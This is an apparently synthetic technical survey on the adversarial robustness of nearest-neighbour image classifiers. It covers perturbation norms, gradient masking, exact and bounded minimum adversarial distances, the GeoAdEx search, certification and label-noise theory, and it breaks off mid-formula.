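# Adversarial robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers, on raw inputs and on learned features

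## Nearest-neighbour classifiers, learned features and adversarial inputs

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by finding the stored training examples most similar to it and taking a vote among their labels. This is one of the simplest rules in machine learning. The method is non-parametric, meaning that it predicts directly from the training data, whereas a neural network uses a fixed set of weights fitted to that data.

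An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Neural networks that classify photographs with very few errors can fail on altered copies that look identical to a person. Around 2018 several researchers proposed using a network to compute features of the input and a vote among its nearest neighbours to choose the label. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, ran the neighbour search at every layer of a network. They argued that a small change to an image grows as it passes through the layers, so at some layer the image must move away from the training examples of its true class, and the labels of its neighbours there should reveal the change. This expectation proved difficult to test, in large part because of the vote itself.

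### The neighbour vote

Take training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and some distance between inputs. For a new input $x$, sort the examples from nearest to farthest and write $\pi_i(x)$ for the index of the $i$-th nearest. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) returns

$$\mathrm{knn}(x)=\mathrm{Maj}\left(y_{\pi_1(x)},\dots,y_{\pi_k(x)}\right),$$

where Maj picks the most common label in the list. "Training" consists of storing the data. All the work comes at prediction time, when the classifier has to compare the input with every stored example, unless it uses an approximate search.

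The usual distance is Euclidean, $\|u-v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j (u_j-v_j)^2}$. The main alternative is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both distances rank the neighbours identically. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) use this to simplify their formulas in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*.

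To illustrate the rule, suppose two numbers describe each picture and the classifier has stored four pictures. The new input is a cat at (0, 0), and the last column gives the distances after someone moves it to (0.41, 0).

| Stored example | Label | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (0.41, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | dog | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| (0, 2) | cat | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| (−2, 1) | cat | 2.24 | 2.61 |
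| (3, 0) | dog | 3.00 | 2.59 |

With k = 1, the classifier labels the input a dog because the closest example is a dog. With k = 3, the nearest labels are dog, cat, cat, so the majority vote is correctly cat. After the nudge, the far dog is closer than the second cat and replaces it as the third neighbour. The labels become dog, cat, dog, and the vote changes to dog.

### From pixels to features

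A digital image is already a list of numbers, so kNN can run directly on the pixels. This works for very plain images, such as those in MNIST, a collection of small grey handwritten digits centred on an empty background. In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022), a classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour reaches 97.5% accuracy on MNIST's raw pixels.

CIFAR-10 is harder. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and horses, and the objects vary in size, position and background. In *CIFAR-10* (2016), Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues applied kNN to the 3,072 raw pixel values and classified 33.86% of the test images correctly. Reducing each image to the 30 directions in which the data vary most raised the figure to 41.78%. Convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the time, reached about 93% in the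 same experiments.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look, so a nearest-neighbour classifier that relies on it can pick the wrong neighbours, even though the voting step is sound enough. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with a portrait and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted sideways by a pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, though a viewer would hardly notice the shift and could not miss the covering. Two photographs of the same cat in different corners of the frame may be further apart in pixel distance than a cat and a dog in the same pose.

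A neural network supplies better numbers to compare. It is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before, combines those numbers using its weights, and applies a non-linear transformation. In the notation of Papernot and McDaniel, a network with $l$ layers computes

$$f(x)=f_{l-1}\left(\theta_{l-1},\,f_{l-2}\left(\theta_{l-2},\dots f_0(\theta_0,x)\right)\right),$$

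where $\theta_\lambda$ stands for the weights of layer $\lambda$. The early layers typically respond to simple shapes and colours, later ones to combinations of these that amount to parts of objects, and the last turns the result into a score for each class. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are on the training examples. The vector that a layer outputs for an input is that input's features, or representation, at that layer.

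To run kNN on features, one passes every training image through the network, stores the feature vectors, and measures distances between those vectors instead of between images. The choice of layer matters. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) plots the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and finds the classes mixed together in a shallow layer but in separate clusters in the last ones. Features help even on MNIST, where pixels do well. Sitawarin and Wagner measured 95.74% accuracy for kNN on pixels and 98.83% for a vote over the features of all layers, compared with 99.24% for the network alone.

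The practice has since become routine for testing image networks that learn without labels. For ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, *Growing to See* (2026) stores features for all 1,281,167 training images and takes a vote among between 10 and 200 neighbours, giving closer ones more weight. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses a plain majority among 10 or 20. Simpler classifiers can also show how well such features separate the classes. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) report 80.4% on ImageNet for a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained network whose weights they left unchanged. This is only indirect evidence for kNN, because a linear classifier, unlike a neighbour vote, fits its own weights to the labels.

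However, learned features can make a nearest-neighbour classifier less robust. The attacker changes pixels, but the classifier compares features, and the network that computes them may turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features.

### Adversarial inputs and budgets

Whether a change $\delta$ added to an image $x$ counts as slight depends on how its size is measured, and most of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$, is the ordinary length of the change. The ℓ∞ norm, $\max_j|\delta_j|$, is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum size, in the stated norm, of the change an attacker may make.

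The two norms permit different attacks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An ℓ2 budget of 2 allows an attacker to turn four pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 by about 0.07. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 rules out the first attack but allows a shift of 0.2 in every pixel, which has an ℓ2 length of 5.6. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. Neither norm matches human perception closely, as Sitawarin and Wagner concede, and researchers use them largely to keep results comparable.

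The standard attack on an ordinary network is projected gradient descent. Despite its name, it raises the loss, and it does this by changing the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the loss increases fastest, moves the image slightly in that direction, and projects it back into the budget if it has moved outside.

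The attacker's knowledge also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its settings and its training data. The training data are essential for attacking kNN because they serve the same role as a network's weights. An adaptive attack is also designed for the particular defence being tested. Defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks because, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, one working attack refutes a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can work.

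The defence against which researchers usually compare others is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small at the worst point within the budget around each training example:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right].$$

In practice, the inner maximum is approximated by running the gradient attack on each batch of training images, and the outer minimum by training on the results. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the method works by hiding the gradients that attacks need. A network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels. They also note that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection under other norms.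 *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still uses the method as a benchmark, comparing adversarially trained networks with kernel machines, which, like kNN, classify inputs by their similarity to training examples.

### Two measures of robustness

One way to score a classifier is robust accuracy: fix a budget, attack every test input within it, and count the share that the classifier still gets right. The other way drops the budget and looks for the smallest change that works. For an input $x$ with true label $y$ and a classifier $c$, the minimum adversarial distance is

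$$\rho(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : c(x+\delta)\neq y\},$$

and papers report its mean over a set of test inputs. The mean can hide a good deal. If half the inputs fail at a distance of 0.5 and half at 3.5, the mean is 2, the same as for a classifier on which every input fails at exactly 2. At a budget of 1 the first has a robust accuracy of 50% and the second of 100%.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on $\rho(x)$, because a smaller change might also have worked. In the toy case, sliding the cat along the horizontal axis flips the vote at a distance of 0.40. Sliding it at a slight downward angle, straight towards the line where the second cat and the far dog are equally distant, flips the vote at 0.392. Attacks can therefore overestimate both the minimum distance and robust accuracy, since an input counts as robust if the attack fails on it, even when a change that would work exists.

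Attacks can greatly overestimate the smallest perturbation that changes a kNN's prediction. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) compares attacks on a kNN that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. For k = 1, an exact method exists and gave a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.4753. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack gave 3.4337, almost 40% too high, and their improved attack gave 2.7475.

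The exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as k grows, so the error of an attack's estimate is unknown. On all ten digits with k = 5, the older attack put the mean distance at 3.3185 and the newer one put it at 2.1869 for the same classifier. An adversarially trained network, the best-known defence, scored 2.8263 under a separate standard attack. Plain kNN on pixels therefore looked more robust than that network under the older attack, but clearly less robust under the newer one. Both 2.1869 and 2.8263 are only upper bounds on the true mean distances.

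### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

These attacks have unusual difficulty with kNN because the gradient of the vote is zero wherever it exists. As the toy cat moves to the right, the share of votes for "cat" stays at two thirds up to 0.40, then drops to one third. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself. Similarly, in any number of dimensions, space divides into regions (Voronoi cells) within which the k nearest examples, and therefore the vote, stay the same. An attack that starts at the origin computes a gradient of zero and does not move, although a short step would be enough to produce a wrong answer.

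Taking the nearest-neighbour vote on a network's features instead of on raw pixels still gives the attacker no gradient to follow. By the chain rule, the gradient of the vote with respect to the pixels is the gradient of the vote with respect to the features, multiplied by the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels. The first factor is zero, so the product is zero, however smooth or vulnerable the network is.

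Researchers call this gradient masking: gradient attacks fail only because the classifier lacks useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients being missing, random or numerically useless. Using attacks designed to get round this, they defeated six of the seven completely and one in part, within the budgets the defenders had set. One of their methods applies naturally to kNN. The attacker runs the real classifier forwards to get its prediction, but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute for the part that has no gradient.

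They also listed symptoms of masking. One is that random guessing within the budget finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss, and another is that attacks that do not use the gradient beat those that do. A larger budget should also bring more success, and an unlimited one should bring total success, since the attacker can simply replace the image. A naive gradient attack on kNN falls far short of total success even with an unlimited budget. Yet for k = 1 an attacker can succeed without a gradient by moving the input in a straight line towards any stored example of another class, because the label must change by the time the input reaches that example.

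A kNN classifier may be hard to fool even though it has no gradients, and nobody designed its vote to frustrate attackers. But adding a neighbour vote on top of a network both moves the boundary between the classes and hinders gradient-based attacks, the usual way to find that boundary. A higher robustness score could therefore reflect a real gain in robustness or only a weaker attack.

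## How far an input must move to change a nearest-neighbour vote

When a classifier compares raw inputs and uses only the nearest example (k = 1), geometry gives the minimum adversarial distance exactly. The same geometry applies for larger k, but the number of cases to check grows so quickly that most methods compute only upper and lower bounds on the distance.

### The boundary between two examples

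Let $a$ be a stored example of the input's own class and $b$ an example of another class. To find the points that are equally far from both, subtract one squared distance from the other:

$$\|z-b\|^2-\|z-a\|^2 = 2\,z\cdot(a-b)+\|b\|^2-\|a\|^2 .$$

The terms in $\|z\|^2$ cancel, so the difference is linear in $z$, and the points where it equals zero form a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more. The boundary passes through the midpoint between $a$ and $b$, at right angles to the segment joining them. As an input $x$ moves straight towards the boundary, the difference shrinks by $2\|a-b\|$ for every unit of distance. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is therefore

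$$d(x;a,b)=\frac{\|x-b\|^2-\|x-a\|^2}{2\,\|a-b\|}.$$

A cruder guarantee does not require computing the boundary. Moving an input $x$ by $r$ changes its distance to any stored example by at most $r$. If $a$ is the nearest example of the input's own class and $b$ is the nearest example of any other class, the label cannot change while $r$ is less than half the gap $\|x-b\|-\|x-a\|$. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for inputs on which the classifier is "confident", meaning that $a$ is much closer than $b$. The argument works in any norm, whereas the boundary formula is specific to Euclidean distance. In the Euclidean case the formula is at least as good, because it equals half the gap multiplied by $(\|x-b\|+\|x-a\|)/\|a-b\|$, which is at least 1 by the triangle inequality.

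Even the crude version guarantees that a training example keeps its label until it has moved half the distance to the nearest example of another class, because it starts at distance zero from its own stored copy. Adversarially trained networks have no such guarantee, and the same paper shows training images that one such network mislabels after tiny changes.

### A worked example

Suppose an input is at $x=(1,0)$. The classifier has stored two examples of the input's class, at $(0,0)$ and $(3,1)$, and one example of another class, at $b=(4,0)$. Their distances from $x$ are 1, 2.24 and 3, so the classifier labels $x$ correctly.

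The formula gives a distance of $(9-1)/(2\cdot 4)=1$ from $x$ to the boundary between $(0,0)$ and $b$, which is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 2. Moving $x$ to $(2,0)$ does not change the label, because the nearest example there is $(3,1)$, which also has the correct label. To get a wrong label, an attacker must move the input closer to $b$ than to both own-class examples. The boundary between $(3,1)$ and $b$ is $(9-5)/(2\sqrt2)=\sqrt2$ from $x$, and its nearest point to $x$ is $(2,-1)$. That point is also on the vertical line, so it is equally far from all three examples, and any small further move towards $b$ changes the label. The minimum adversarial distance is therefore $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

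In geometric terms, the attacker has to reach the Voronoi cell of $b$, the region of points closer to $b$ than to any other stored example. In this example the cell is a wedge with its corner at $(2,-1)$. With many examples in many dimensions the cell is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the task is to find its nearest point to $x$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, write this as

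$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x+\delta-b\|^2\le\|x+\delta-a_i\|^2\ \text{ for every own-class example } a_i .$$

The cancellation above makes every constraint linear in $\delta$, so minimising the squared length of $\delta$ is a convex quadratic program. Such a program can be solved in polynomial time, and every local minimum is global. Solving it once for each other-class example $b$ and keeping the shortest $\delta$ gives the exact minimum adversarial distance. Each program omits constraints from the remaining other-class examples. This can enlarge the region around $b$, but it does not affect the final minimum, because the attack succeeds whichever other-class example ends up nearest.

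Finding this distance is tractable, although the corresponding problem is NP-hard for ReLU neural networks and for ensembles of decision trees. Computing the full Voronoi diagram of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions takes time of order $n\log n+n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$, and the exponent is 392 for MNIST's 784 pixels. The quadratic program avoids this computation because it finds the nearest point of a cell without listing the cell's faces and corners.

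### Why a straight walk is not optimal

In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner turned the straight-line attack on k = 1 into an algorithm. For each example of another class, it moves from the input towards that example until the label changes, and it keeps the shortest such move. They stated that this finds the optimal adversarial input when k = 1.

The worked example is a counterexample. The only available walk runs along the horizontal axis towards $(4,0)$. The label does not change at $(2,0)$, and the walk reaches the boundary with $(3,1)$ only at $(3,0)$, after a distance of 2. The walk meets that boundary at 45 degrees, so it is $\sqrt2$ times as long as the shortest route, which meets it at a right angle.

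The error grows at shallower angles. Suppose the only own-class example is at $(3.99,\,0.2)$. A move of about 0.05 is then enough to change the label, but an input moved straight towards $(4,0)$ must travel 0.995, about twenty times as far. Wang and colleagues, who pointed out the error, note that the ratio of the two distances has no upper limit.

### Lower bounds from the dual problem

A guarantee requires a lower bound on the minimum distance. The quadratic program supplies lower bounds through its dual, a companion problem that assigns a weight $\lambda_i\ge 0$ to each own-class example. Write $c_i=(\|x-b\|^2-\|x-a_i\|^2)/2$ and $v=\sum_i\lambda_i(b-a_i)$. Each constraint then amounts to $\delta\cdot(b-a_i)\ge c_i$. Multiplying each one by its weight and adding them up gives $\delta\cdot v\ge\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$. For any two vectors, $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\ge\delta\cdot v-\tfrac12\|v\|^2$,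 and so

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i c_i-\tfrac12\|v\|^2 .$$

This inequality holds for every choice of weights and every change $\delta$ that reaches $b$'s side of all the boundaries. The best weights make the two sides of the inequality equal, so solving the dual exactly gives the exact distance.

Putting all the weight on a single own-class example and choosing it optimally gives back the distance to one boundary. The result is a lower bound that requires no solver:

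$$\rho(x)\ \ge\ \min_{b}\ \max_{a}\ \frac{\max\left(\|x-b\|^2-\|x-a\|^2,\,0\right)}{2\,\|a-b\|}.$$

To reach $b$'s cell, the input must cross every boundary between $b$ and an own-class example, so it must move at least the distance to the farthest of these boundaries. The bound takes the minimum over $b$ because the attacker may choose the target. In the worked example, the bound is $\max(1,\sqrt2)=\sqrt2$, which happens to be exact.

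Adding a third own-class example at $(3,-1)$ moves the corner of the wedge to $(3,0)$. The true distance is now 2 and the straight walk is optimal, but no single boundary is more than $\sqrt2$ away, so a bound based on one boundary is too small. If we instead spread the weight, with $\lambda=1$ on both $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, then $v=(2,0)$ and each $c_i=2$. The right-hand side is $4-2=2$, and the bound on $\|\delta\|$ is $\sqrt{2\cdot2}=2$, which equals the true distance.

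Solving the program for one target $b$ already gives a successful attack, and so an upper bound on how far the input must move. A certificate, which gives a lower bound, takes more work because it has to cover every possible target, since the attacker could use any example left out.

### Making the exact calculation fast

For one MNIST test image, about 54,000 examples belong to other classes, and each requires its own quadratic program. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one program with 6,000 stored examples. They reduced the computing time in three ways.

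The algorithm sorts the other-class examples by distance from the input and solves the programs for the nearest ones first, which usually produces a short adversarial change early on. It then screens the rest, skipping any $b$ whose quickly computed lower bound already exceeds the shortest change found so far, because that $b$ cannot improve the answer. Sorting and screening together left an average of 2.53 programs to solve per MNIST image, against 25.49 with screening alone.

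Within each remaining program, nearly all the weights are zero. A weight can be positive only if the solution lies exactly on the corresponding boundary, and in a sample of 100 programs this happened for about 50 of some 7,600 own-class examples. A further rule discards many of the other examples in advance, because the constraint from $a_i$ has no effect if $x$ is so much closer to $b$ than to $a_i$ that no change of the relevant size could reverse the order. For the rest, the solver starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one that is expected to give the largest improvement. On a tenth of the MNIST training data, this method was more than 60 times faster than standard solvers.

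The table gives their mean ℓ2 distances for 100 correctly classified test images. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing.

| Method, k = 1 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from single boundaries | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Quadratic program for the nearest other-class example only | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Best of ten straight walks | 1.755 | 1.413 |
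| Walk towards the average image of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

The best of ten straight walks overestimates the minimum distance by 18% on MNIST and 25% on Fashion-MNIST, so the flaw in the straight-line argument matters on real images as well as contrived ones. Ten walks per image also took longer than the exact method, at 512 seconds compared with 178 for the MNIST sample. The solver-free lower bound comes within 8% of the true minimum on MNIST and 5% on Fashion-MNIST.

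These distances slightly understate how far an attacker must move an input, because the program as stated allows pixel values below black or above white. Excluding those values would just add more linear constraints, which could only increase the distances.

The same approach handles the ℓ∞ norm, with linear programs in place of quadratic ones. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the exact calculation showed that an attacker could make a classifier with k = 1 err on 27.06% of test images. A small convolutional network erred on 81.68% under attack, and a standard verification method could not guarantee any of its predictions. The network did better on unaltered images, with an error rate of 1.07% against 3.41%. An error rate above 80% at so small a budget suggests that the network was not adversarially trained, so the comparison does not test kNN against the best available defence. On Fashion-MNIST,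 the error rates under attack were much closer, at 78.25% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 81.85% for the network, and the nearest-neighbour classifier erred on 23.47% of unaltered images. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the nearest-neighbour classifier is the better model, and they expect it to do badly on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet even without an attack.

### Several neighbours

When k is greater than 1, the input space divides into order-k Voronoi cells, one for each possible set of k nearest examples. Crossing a facet (a flat piece of a cell's surface) replaces one of the k neighbours with another example.

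There are at most $\binom{n}{k}$ cells, one for each way to choose k neighbours from n examples. Each cell has at most $k(n-k)$ facets, because any of its k neighbours can be swapped for any of the $n-k$ other examples. For MNIST's 60,000 training images and k = 5, these limits are about $6.5\times10^{21}$ cells and 299,975 facets per cell. Many of the possible cells are empty, but there is no quick way to list the non-empty ones.

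*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2019) presents an attack that works on any classifier that divides space into flat-sided convex regions and gives each region one label, including kNN, decision trees and random forests. The attack finds the nearest point in each region with a different label and returns the closest of these points. It is provably optimal for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and its running time is proportional to the number of regions times a polynomial in the number of constraints and dimensions. This is practical for k = 1 but not for larger k, where the paper uses an approximation that searches only the regions containing the 50 nearest training examples with a different label.

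They tested the exact and approximate attacks under the ℓ∞ norm on nine two-class datasets. They mainly wanted a strong attack for assessing adversarial pruning, their defence, which deletes training examples that lie too close to another class. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with each image reduced to 25 numbers, the exact attack on k = 1 needed a mean change of 0.070, compared with 0.161 for the best earlier attack. For k = 3, the approximate attack needed 0.097, compared with 0.221. It beat the earlier attacks for k = 3 on all nine datasets, but its results are only upper bounds on the smallest change needed, and how close they are to it is unknown. The approximate attack searches only cells that contain a training example. There are at most n of these, while the total number of cells can grow roughly as $n^k$, so it skips most of them.

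Wang and colleagues obtained a lower bound for k above 1 that takes no more computation as k grows. With k = 3 and two classes, the attacker needs two other-class examples among the three nearest, so one own-class example may stay close. For each other-class example $b$, the method finds the distance from the input to the boundary between $b$ and each own-class example, then takes the second largest, since the attacker may leave one boundary uncrossed. The bound is the second smallest of these values over all $b$, since two such examples must come close. For any odd k, both steps use the $(k+1)/2$-th value instead of the second.

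On a task with only 0s and 8s, the mean certified distance was 2.268 for k = 1 and 2.183 for k = 9, while the best attack's distance rose from 2.494 to 3.786. The paper describes both bounds as tight, which is fair for k = 1, where the attack's distance is 10% above the certified one, but at k = 9 it is 73% above. These figures are consistent with the true minimum distance rising substantially with k or hardly changing.

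Computing the minimum adversarial distance is probably inherently hard. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) studies the same problem as counterfactual explanation, which tells a user the smallest change to an input that would have produced a different label. The paper shows that the problem is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter. Under assumptions that most complexity theorists accept, this means the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with k.

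### Searching outwards with GeoAdEx

Despite a worst-case result, methods can still do well on typical data, where a cell with the wrong label may lie close to the input. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, proposed GeoAdEx, an algorithm that examines cells in order of distance and stops at the first one with a wrong label.

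GeoAdEx keeps a priority queue of facets, ordered by their distance from the input. It starts by adding the facets of the cell that contains the input. It then removes the nearest facet from the queue and checks the majority label in the cell on the other side. If that label differs from the input's true label, the distance to the facet is the answer. Otherwise, GeoAdEx marks the cell as visited, adds its facets to the queue and again removes the nearest one.

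The worked example with own-class examples at $(0,0)$ and $(3,1)$ illustrates the search for k = 1. The input at $(1,0)$ starts in the cell of $(0,0)$, which has two facets. The one shared with $(3,1)$ is 0.63 away, and the one shared with $b$ is $\sqrt2$ away. The full boundary between $(0,0)$ and $b$ is only 1 away, but the facet is just the part that borders the cell, which begins at $(2,-1)$. GeoAdEx removes the nearer facet, enters the cell of $(3,1)$, finds the correct label and adds that cell's facet with $b$, which is also $\sqrt2$ away. The next facet it removes leads into $b$'s cell, and the search ends with the exact answer.

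The search removes facets from the queue in order of distance, so no point closer to the input than the last facet removed can have a wrong label. If the search runs out of time, the distance to that facet is a certified lower bound on the minimum adversarial change, and the shortest adversarial change found so far is an upper bound. In the example, stopping after one step would leave the minimum between 0.63 and 1.41. Sitawarin and colleagues write that no earlier approach for kNN offered both guarantees, although Wang and colleagues had already published upper and lower bounds for k above 1.

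Finding a cell's facets takes most of the computation. A naive version tests all $k(n-k)$ possible swaps, each with a quadratic program that either returns the distance to the facet or shows that the facet does not exist. A theorem in the paper reduces the number of swaps to test, because a point outside the current k neighbours can join them across a facet only if its order-1 cell touches the order-1 cell of at least one of them. GeoAdEx also discards any facet farther away than the smallest adversarial change found so far. It first runs the gradient-based attack that Sitawarin and Wagner published in 2020, so that it has a change to compare against from the start. This step cut total running time by 2% to 75%, depending on the dataset.

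In high dimensions, even the order-1 neighbours take too much computation to find. For larger problems, GeoAdEx therefore replaces them with the m stored examples closest to each member, so it tests at most $k^2m$ facets per cell. This can miss facets, and therefore whole cells, so the result may not be optimal and the early-stopping distance is no longer a lower bound. It can also make facets appear closer than they are. For facets that lead to a wrong label, GeoAdEx checks the distance against the full set of constraints, so its final output is still an adversarial input and its distance is still an upper bound on the smallest adversarial change.

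The tests covered seven datasets, with 100 random test points in each of ten runs. Compared with the best rival attack on each dataset, GeoAdEx reduced the mean ℓ2 distance by an average of 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. It had the smallest mean on all seven datasets for k = 3 and 5, but on only four for k = 7. For k = 3, the distance fell by about 25% on Covtype and Diabetes, 14% on Australian, and less than 4% on the other four, where the confidence intervals overlap. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how thoroughly the classes mix. On synthetic data drawn from two overlapping Gaussians in 20 dimensions, GeoAdEx's advantage reached a factor of five, presumably because overlapping classes create many small cells near the input that other attacks miss.

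GeoAdEx sometimes took ten times as long as the second-best attack. On Australian and Diabetes, with about a second per input, at least one other attack was both faster and more accurate. Given more time, GeoAdEx kept finding shorter changes while the others barely improved, and its final changes were 10% shorter than theirs on Australian, 15% on Covtype and 20% on Diabetes. Earlier estimates of kNN robustness on these datasets were too high by at least that much, and for k above 1 nobody knows how far the true minimum is below GeoAdEx's result.

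### Certifying a fixed budget

Many applications only need to know whether any change within a given budget can alter the vote. A certifier tries to prove that the vote is the same for every input the attacker can reach within that budget. It is sound if the attacker cannot change the vote on any input it certifies, and complete if it certifies every input whose vote the attacker cannot change.

A simple sound certifier bounds the distance to each stored example separately. In the worked example, an ℓ∞ budget of $r$ lets the attacker reach any point in a square around $(1,0)$. Within the square, the squared distance to $(0,0)$ is at most $(1+r)^2+r^2$, and the squared distance to $(4,0)$ is at least $(3-r)^2$. If the first bound is smaller than the second, the other-class example can never be nearest. This proves the label safe for budgets up to about 0.90. The true ℓ∞ minimum is 1, again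 reached at $(2,-1)$, so for budgets between 0.90 and 1 the input is safe but the certifier cannot prove it. The gap arises because the first bound is reached only at corners of the square and the second only at the middle of a side, so no single input reaches both.

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) states that earlier certifiers for kNN were sound but incomplete, leaving many robust inputs without a certificate. Its method is both sound and complete. It divides the attacker's region into hypercubes and builds an "adversarial proximity precedence graph" to analyse the order in which stored examples can come closest. The paper reports that the method is scalable and achieves much higher certification rates than existing techniques on widely used datasets. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns the worst case.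 When the attacker's budget is small, most stored examples are too far from the region to enter the vote, so only the few others need close analysis.

All these exact methods assume that the attacker moves the input in the same space where the classifier measures distance. If the classifier compares learned features while the attacker changes pixels, the Voronoi cells still have flat sides in feature space, but the corresponding sets of images generally do not. A certificate then also needs a bound on how far a change in pixels can move the features.

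## How the number of neighbours and the training data affect robustness

An exact distance applies to one classifier with one set of stored examples, so it does not show whether more training data or a larger k would make the classifier harder to fool. That depends mostly on whether the classes overlap. Where they do, labels are partly random, and a vote among a few neighbours reproduces the randomness.

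### Why a fixed number of neighbours fails on noisy labels

With two classes, 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input at $x$ has label 1. If $\eta(x)=0.9$, one in ten such inputs has label 0, either because someone mislabelled it or because the input does not determine the label. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every $x$ its more probable label. It has the highest possible accuracy but still errs on some share $R^*$ of inputs.

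Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius of a classifier at $x$ as the distance to the closest point that the classifier labels differently from $x$. This equals the minimum adversarial distance when the classifier labels $x$ correctly. They also define astuteness at radius $r$ as the probability that the classifier labels a random input correctly and has a robustness radius of at least $r$ at that input. Astuteness is in effect robust accuracy against a perfect attacker.

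Their first theorem is for a fixed $k$. Suppose that inputs have a probability density, $x$ lies where inputs occur, $\eta$ is continuous near $x$, and $\eta(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Then the robustness radius of kNN at $x$ converges in probability to zero as the number of training examples $n$ grows.

The proof uses $M$ disjoint smaller balls inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Once $n$ is large enough, each smaller ball probably contains at least $k$ examples, so the $k$ nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it, and no two centres share a neighbour. At each centre, all $k$ neighbours have label 1 with probability at least $q^k$, where $q$ is the smallest value of $\eta$ in the balls. The chance that this happens at none of the centres is at most $(1-q^k)^M$, which goes to zero as $M$ grows. The same argument works for label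 0. With enough data, some point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ therefore gets label 1 and another gets label 0, so one of them gets a different label from $x$.

A larger k delays this failure but does not prevent it. If one label in ten is wrong and k = 1, an attacker needs about 44 separate neighbourhoods within reach to have a 99% chance that at least one of them has a wrong majority label. With k = 5 the number is about 540, and with k = 21 it is about 3.4 million. More training data puts more neighbourhoods in the same ball, so for any fixed k the attacker eventually has enough.

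Label noise reduces ordinary accuracy far less than astuteness. With k = 1, accuracy converges to $1-2R^*(1-R^*)$, which is 82% if a tenth of the labels are wrong everywhere, while astuteness on the same data converges to zero at every radius. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that kNN with a fixed k does become robust at $x$ when there is no noise nearby, meaning that $\eta$ is exactly 0 or exactly 1 throughout the area around $x$.

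### Letting k grow with the data

If k increases with $n$, the random labels average out. For accuracy alone, it is enough that k goes to infinity while $k/n$ goes to zero. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's robustness theorem needs much faster growth. In $d$ dimensions it requires

$$k_n \ \ge\ C\,\frac{\sqrt{dn\log n+n\log(1/\delta)}}{\Delta_n},$$

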